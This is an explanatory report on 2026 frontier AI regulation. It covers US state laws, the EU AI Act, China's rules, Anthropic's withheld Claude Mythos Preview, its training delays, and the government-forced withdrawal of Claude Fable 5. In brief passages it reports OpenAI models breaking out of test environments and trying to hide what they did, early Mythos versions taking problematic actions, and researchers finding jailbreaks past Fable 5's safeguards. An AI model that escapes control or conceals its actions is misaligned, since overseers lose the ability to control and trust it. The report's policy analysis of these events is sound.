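AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California law. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat much of that law word for word.

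| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Same | Same |
| Documents | Safety framework; report with each new model; regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Same, plus a company disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
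| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on critical safety risks | None in the act | Yes, for the same staff |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
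| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws", a common complaint from companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sees "a de facto national compliance standard", since developers will offer their best models in all three states. The second description is more accurate, because a company that meets the strictest deadline and commissions the Illinois audit will have done most of what the other two laws require. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40%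 of the US AI market. Congress could still override all three laws.

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Neither Grok's sexualised images nor the deaths that families attribute to GPT-4o would meet this definition.

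A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets its thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also follow the framework, which makes a previously voluntary policy enforceable. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. However, the company chooses its own thresholds, and none of the laws requires a framework to name a level of risk at which the company will withhold a model.

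A company must publish its report on a new model before or at release. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Such a rule would have made that harder, because the legal test is computing power, not the company's opinion. Google called its first public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and could perhaps have relied on an exception for models given to outsiders mainly for evaluation.

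Developers with less revenue only have to publish basic facts such as a model's intended uses, report incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that ignored these duties would not face them.

The state laws also cover unreleased models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months by default. This would include a model like Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2". In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to it. The public can't see these summaries.

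### Incidents, registration and audits

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A model's escape from control or the theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

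The break-ins by OpenAI's models in July 2026 are not reported to have injured anyone, so OpenAI probably had to report them under SB 53 only if the models' attempts to hide what they had done fell into that last category. The duty to report would have been clearer under SB 1047, whose definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Any report OpenAI did file is exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries in January 2027, but without identifying the companies.

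New York and Illinois will also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and the people officials should contact. Neither law lets the agency reject a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is closer to registration than licensing. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, and those rules may eventually matter more than the registration.

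Only Illinois requires an independent audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of its report within 30 days. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that promised very little.

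### Legal protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. The company may not punish them for reporting this or make them sign a contract that prevents them from doing so. OpenAI's old exit terms could no longer stop such an employee from going to the attorney general.

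Under SB 53, if an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. That would help in a dispute like the one over the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, but only if the employee had made a protected report beforehand. The law does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside research group, although the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted such disclosures protected as a last resort.

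Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. OpenAI's directors learned of an unapproved GPT-4 test by chance. Such a channel would have given them a formal source of information, though a quarterly summary could arrive long after a launch.

SB 1047 would have protected all employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. SB 53 might not protect a contractor who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, or an engineer on the training team. California's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report illegal conduct, however. Illinois copied most of California's protections, but not its rules on proof, legal fees and emergency court orders. Employees in New York have to rely on general employment law.

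### The EU's rules on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that limit, so the Commission should hear about most frontier models while they are still in training.

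The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. A company can break these rules even if it has kept every promise in its own framework, because the Act requires it to actually reduce the risk.

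A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to release a model that exceeds that level. They also agree to send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.

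Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, access models to evaluate them, and require companies to reduce risks. The Commission says it can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for ignoring a request to withdraw a model.

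The Commission cannot veto a release in advance, but once a model is on the market, the Commission has a constrained power that critics of a government veto might accept. It must let the company respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. A withdrawal would apply only in the EU and would not affect open weights that people have already downloaded.

By early December 2026 the Commission seems to have announced no fines or withdrawals under these powers. It calls private technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", and told them that in one important way "nothing changes in August". This may be a sensible start while the tests are still uncertain, and the threat of fines may well make companies more cooperative. But outsiders can't tell what the Commission asked for or whether any company changed a release as a result.

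Staffing may also limit what the Commission can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain. The report found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package that also banned sexualised-image tools, did not delay these powers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Those rules cover how people use AI in sensitive settings, while the rules on frontier models apply to the developer. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, under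 a transitional rule in the original Act.

EU law protects whistleblowers more strongly than California law does, but it probably regulates companies' internal use of models less. The EU's general whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, and it protects people who go public when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the EU market, so they may not apply to a model that the company keeps internal.

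### China's assessment and filing before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the Chinese public a service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, it must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this includes any general chatbot. Filing works much like licensing, because officials test the service themselves and can require the company to fix problems before they accept the filing. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted 346 services.

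The assessment screens for 31 risks listed in a 2024 technical standard, which a later national standard builds on. The list begins with content that threatens state power, national unity or "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second sample, which includes legitimate questions about Chinese history and politics, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive subject.

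Under the standard, companies should also watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for any of these. A Chinese company could therefore wait months for permission to launch a chatbot without any official establishing whether the model poses the kinds of danger that American and European laws cover. The filing rule shows that a government can make companies wait for approval and still have a competitive AI industry. It also shows that a government with that power may use it to control a model's answers, which is one of the main arguments against government vetoes.

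China's rules exempt organisations that develop AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover purely internal use. They do not mention open weights, so as written they require approval for a public service that runs on a model, but not for posting the model's weights online. Under the 2024 standard, a Chinese service built on someone else's model had to use one already on file, which gave Chinese developers a reason to seek approval. The rules provide almost no check for users abroad, who can download the weights directly.

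### A company with $10 billion in revenue breaks its framework

Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion has published a framework that forbids releasing a model until a safeguard against biological misuse is ready. The safeguard needs six more weeks, but the company releases the model anyway.

| Law | Largest fine for a first violation | Share of yearly revenue | Power to stop the release |
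|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 0.01% | None in the act |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million | 0.01% | None on safety grounds |
| Illinois, from 2028 | $1 million | 0.01% | None on safety grounds |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| China | 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million | 0.014% | Regulator can hold up the filing or suspend the service |
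| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | $50 million, if the computing power for training cost $500 million | 0.5% | Court could have issued an injunction |

The fines are for different offences. The three states would punish the company for breaking its own framework. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk, and the broken framework would be good evidence of that. China does not require such a framework, so its row shows the highest ordinary fine under the Cybersecurity Law, which the 2023 rules rely on for penalties. The fine under SB 1047 would also have required harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

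If the new model would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, or $1 billion a year, each week of waiting costs about $19 million in sales, and six weeks cost about $115 million. The model's sales would cover a $1 million fine in about nine hours, and all three state fines together come to less than 3% of the sales lost by waiting six weeks. The European fine is larger than those lost sales, but a company that considered only the money would wait only if it thought the chance of the full fine was above 38%. These figures overstate the cost of delay, since some customers would buy six weeks later and sales are not profit. They also leave out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation.

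The state fines could be larger than the amounts in the table, because the laws do not specify how to count violations. If the company also falsely claimed that it had followed its framework, that would be another violation, for which New York or Illinois could fine it up to $3 million. An attorney general might count further violations for each model or each missing document. California would need to prove 300 violations of SB 53 to reach the European maximum.

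California's attorney general may also be able to stop the release under the Unfair Competition Law, although SB 53 does not mention this option. A release that breaks SB 53 is arguably an unlawful business practice under that law, which the nonprofits also rely on in their suit to stop frontier development. SB 53 adds to a company's duties under other laws. The company would reply that the legislature chose a fine as the remedy after an earlier bill that allowed injunctions had failed. No court seems to have ruled on this.

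### Disclosure without a power to halt

The main criticism of the American laws is that the government can learn of a danger under them but can't act in time. A developer can publish its risk assessment when it releases the model. Even if the developer reported that the model could help to build a biological weapon, none of the three laws would allow the agency reading the assessment to order a delay. The company has to give reasons, but the consequence it faces is small and comes after the release.

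Defenders of disclosure reply that it creates evidence. The Raine family had to rely on press reports and later disclosures for its claim that testing was rushed. After a catastrophe, disclosure would give a victim's lawyers a dated statement of what the company had tested and found, and a framework setting out what it considered careful. A jury would probably be unsympathetic to a company that had ignored its own rules.

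An attorney general can also punish a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk without proving that it hurt anyone. The whistleblower rules make this threat more credible because a safety researcher who knows that a published report is wrong may tell the attorney general. But the laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and companies may redact trade secrets and security details. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the unredacted safety protocol on request. SB 53 only requires the company to keep the unredacted information for five years, so the attorney general would probably have to demand it in an investigation.

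Disclosure rules may also lead companies to write vaguer frameworks. A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model can be fined for breaking the promise, while one that promises only to "consider" holding it back can release it legally. EU law avoids part of this problem because the Commission can judge a company by the Act's own standard as well as by the company's promises.

Despite these weaknesses, there is a good case for starting with disclosure, mainly because a ban requires someone to decide when a risk is unreasonable, and even Anthropic struggles to interpret its own tests. A few years of reports could teach officials what good testing looks like before they have to overrule a company. SB 53 leaves room for later rules by stating that further legislation may be needed, though California's legislature had in mind smaller developers and models behind the frontier.

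Officials will have little to learn from for a while. The first reports under the New York law will arrive in 2027, and Illinois will not require its first audit until 2028, about two years after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments.

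## Claude Mythos Preview: a company withholds its own model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding ways to break into computers. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Neither American law nor the company's own scaling policy required Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic alone decided that it was too dangerous for the public and which organisations would get early access.

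### What the tests found

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's makers don't yet know about and so have had no chance to fix.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for security flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then filtered out the trivial findings.

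Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

The bigger change was in building exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect it in their models too.

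Carlini and colleagues admitted that outsiders would find some of these claims hard to verify, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that anyone could later confirm that Anthropic had them in April. They also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

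### Why Anthropic refused a general release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's cyber skills as the main reason for withholding it. These skills can help both defenders and attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as happened with earlier tools for finding bugs, but think attackers might benefit first if developers release such models carelessly.

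A footnote in the system card adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Two months earlier, Anthropic had removed the policy's general promise to pause. Under the revised policy, it judged the catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview to be low, so it could have released the model without breaking its own rules. Withholding it speaks well of Anthropic's judgment in April, but the rules don't require the company to be as cautious with later models.

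Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before. The system card reports that early versions took a few problematic actions, and that the company discovered some weaknesses in its safety processes only after internal use began. The accompanying risk report says that staff used Mythos Preview "heavily" for coding and generating data. Withholding the model therefore protected the public from misuse by customers, but it did not protect them from what the model might do inside Anthropic.

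### Who got access

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. Members could use the model only for cybersecurity. The partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* and the groups described in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) were as follows:

| Date | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 11 launch partners | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks |
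| April 2026 | More than 40 others | Builders and maintainers of critical software, not named in the announcement |
| June 2026 | About 150 others | Organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware |

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone can use and modify.

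All eleven launch partners are American. At least five of them (Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and gained an advantage over any competitor without access. Microsoft and Amazon would belong on any list drawn up on merit, because a flaw in Windows or in Amazon's cloud could affect a large part of the world's businesses. But no outsider reviewed Anthropic's choices, despite its financial ties to several of the partners.

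JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. *After Mythos*, by the American advocacy group ARI, reports that senior federal financial officials held a special meeting with the heads of major US banks within days of the announcement. Banks without access had to prepare for attacks by such models without being able to try one on their own systems. Some governments were better placed. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, and Anthropic consulted the US government before expanding the project. The Trump administration had favoured light regulation of AI, but on 2 June it issued an executive order on screening some frontier models before release. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), by the think tank Stimson Center, attributes this change to Mythos.

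In June, Anthropic explained more fully that it chose members whose software, if successfully attacked, could cause a catastrophe. It estimated that a major attack on most members could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. These criteria are reasonable for a first group, but they favour large suppliers. Norway has fewer than six million people, so an attack that shut down its whole power grid would affect far fewer than 100 million. Anthropic also acknowledged that the first group had included few organisations from power, water and healthcare, where failures could kill people. There seems to be no published procedure for an organisation to appeal against being left out.

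Companies normally choose their customers without outside review, but there is a good argument that access to Mythos Preview called for published criteria and a quick independent review of refusals. An organisation left out of Glasswing had nowhere else to get the same protection, whereas one that cannot buy a particular database can buy another. Anthropic did have reason to hurry, and to keep the group small because every new member is another place from which access can leak. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that within weeks there were reports of unauthorised users getting into Mythos. But neither measure would have required Anthropic to open the model to everyone.

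### Responsible but voluntary

Few critics thought Anthropic should have released the model to everyone in April. Zvi Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of the company, defended the decision to withhold it. In *Claude Mythos*, he argues that a general release would have given anyone with a credit card a way to attack nearly all the world's software. He contrasts Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's initial refusal in 2019 to release GPT-2, which OpenAI worried was dangerous but which turned out to be harmless.

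The findings of Glasswing's members support him. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. If the model had been released publicly, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time. But Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching what the model found, so the number of flaws found overstates how much safer the software had become.

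Just Security accepts that Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was reasonable, but objects that nobody could have required it and that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. It is right that nobody could have required the decision. The American state laws on frontier models include no power to stop a release, and Just Security points out that the EU's AI Act does not specify how far developers must reduce systemic risks.

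The second point did not hold up for long. In June the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, along with its public version. Since August the Commission has also been able to ask for a model's withdrawal. So governments had, or soon acquired, more power to stop a release than Just Security thought. But they would have used that power after a company had released a dangerous model, and a few days of open access might have been enough for attackers to find many flaws.

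ARI cites OpenAI as a developer that may have been less careful. OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework, but released it without safeguards that some critics believed the rating required. This allegation depends on how one reads the framework, which is ambiguous. But if the framework was loose enough to permit the release, another company's voluntary restraint with Mythos Preview gives little assurance about the next model.

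### Control over access

The Stimson Center argues that limiting access to powerful models, even when it works, concentrates control in a few companies and government agencies and diverts attention and money from making software more secure. It favors spreading access widely, supporting open models and investing in patching.

The Stimson Center's main evidence is that any restriction will be short-lived. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. Anthropic itself forecast in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and might release them without adequate safeguards. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. The two sides therefore disagree less about the initial restriction in April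 than about how quickly Anthropic should have widened access afterwards.

The Stimson Center has a good case on that question. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, about 200 had Mythos Preview, or at most one in a thousand of those that would need it. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it describes as the same new model as Mythos 5, configured with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity. The public could now use most of the model's abilities, but defenders outside the chosen group still could not use it for high-risk cybersecurity work, which was what they needed most. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page on the history of these models, access to the later Mythos 5.1 was still limited to "a small set of vetted organizations".

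Open access would have been a poor alternative in April, when makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. To give the model safely to hundreds of thousands of organisations, Anthropic would have had to be confident that none of them would misuse it or let it leak. It released other tools in the meantime, including a product that scans code with its public models. But the longer a company restricts a powerful tool to itself and its partners, the harder it is to justify letting the company alone choose those partners.

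### The accusation of hype

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing. Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate. It was competing for business customers, it went public seven months later, and calling a product too powerful to sell makes it sound impressive.

Independent tests nevertheless found a real advance. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check whether the model's abilities were overhyped, and concluded that it was a major advance in developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was also the ability that most worried Anthropic.

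The tests also found limits. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in the British institute's trials, the April version of the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. But an attacker with some skill, or one with a poorly defended target, would not have needed it to do that.

Within weeks of Altman's criticism, OpenAI limited access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders. Like Anthropic, it decided for itself whom to trust with the model. Altman may have been right that Anthropic enjoyed the publicity, but OpenAI evidently agreed that some cyber abilities were too dangerous to offer to everyone.

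### The delays of November 2026

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had restricted a finished model. By the autumn, Amodei wanted companies to slow down earlier in the process. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, argued that AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that developers had to slow the improvement of their models to let work on safety keep up. On 30 November he published a second essay, which announced or disclosed three measures at Anthropic:

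- **Training.** The company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.
- **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
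- **Research.** As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

Some news reports mixed up the first two. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described it as a delay in releasing the latest model. CyberScoop also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, which goes further than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

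Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

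Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares still rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. Share prices rise for many reasons, but this rise doesn't support the idea that being careful will hurt a company's share price.

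Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Neither had any evidence, and Anthropic's announcement alone is not enough to determine whether the pause changed its plans.

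### How much time one company can buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how far these measures would postpone more dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results from its model:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
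| A 14-day wait before using each new model in AI research | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the industry | About 2 months later; about 3.5 to 5 months later |

The first estimate assumes that Anthropic delays only the pretraining run and continues the rest of its research. Its staff can keep testing new methods, running smaller experiments and improving existing models. When the run starts in January, they can use what they learned, so the company recovers most of the lost time. By this estimate, every two or three weeks of waiting postpones dangerous capabilities by one day.

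The other estimates assume that the waiting period stays in force while AI increasingly speeds up its own development. A repeated wait has a larger effect because each model starts helping to build the next one later, but it doesn't stop research either. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

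All these figures depend on a model of something that has never happened, so they are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but the true figure would have to be many times higher for a single six-week delay to give the world much more time to prepare.

The delay could still be useful. Its stated purpose was to secure and align one model, and six weeks of extra security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. A company can do a good deal to make its own models safer, but much less to affect when someone first builds a dangerous one, because its competitors don't have to wait with it.

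Amodei hopes to influence those competitors through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and rivals then copy the practices. He says rivals have often done so after job candidates told them why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by staying at the front, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more powerful models faster, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that the approach can work for a company that isn't in the lead, but thinks it works better for one that is.

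OpenAI's limited release of its cyber model is some evidence that companies can adopt similar restrictions without a law. But a company gives up little by restricting one dangerous capability while it sells everything else. If it delays training, it risks falling behind its competitors, with no assurance that any of them will delay too. This is why Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to slow down.

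## Claude Fable 5: the US government has a released model withdrawn

In April 2026 Anthropic itself decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. In June the US government overruled the company for the first time, forcing it to withdraw two newer models three days after their release. The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The government had never used that law to cut off an AI model already in wide public use. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

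### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was available to anyone, while Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities at once. But Mowshowitz points out in *American Government Takes Down Claude* that the British institute had found a substantial jailbreak and reported progress towards a universal one. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic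 says the company notified the government of the launch several times and officials did not object.

The government and Anthropic had already fallen out over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. Anthropic cut off the company's access at the government's request, according to a source close to Anthropic. But even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls.

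Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. This is Herrera and Nolan's account, but a source quoted in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials.

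At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, an official phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Dario Amodei then spoke to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials in three calls. Politico reports that he defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

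Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also let their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, use it without a licence. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

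### How export law became a recall power

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

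Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The order applied to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, because a foreign engineer who learns a secret process in California can take that knowledge home without shipping anything. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but people on student or work visas do. The order therefore covered a French user in Boston as well as one in Paris, and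 any Anthropic researcher on a work visa.

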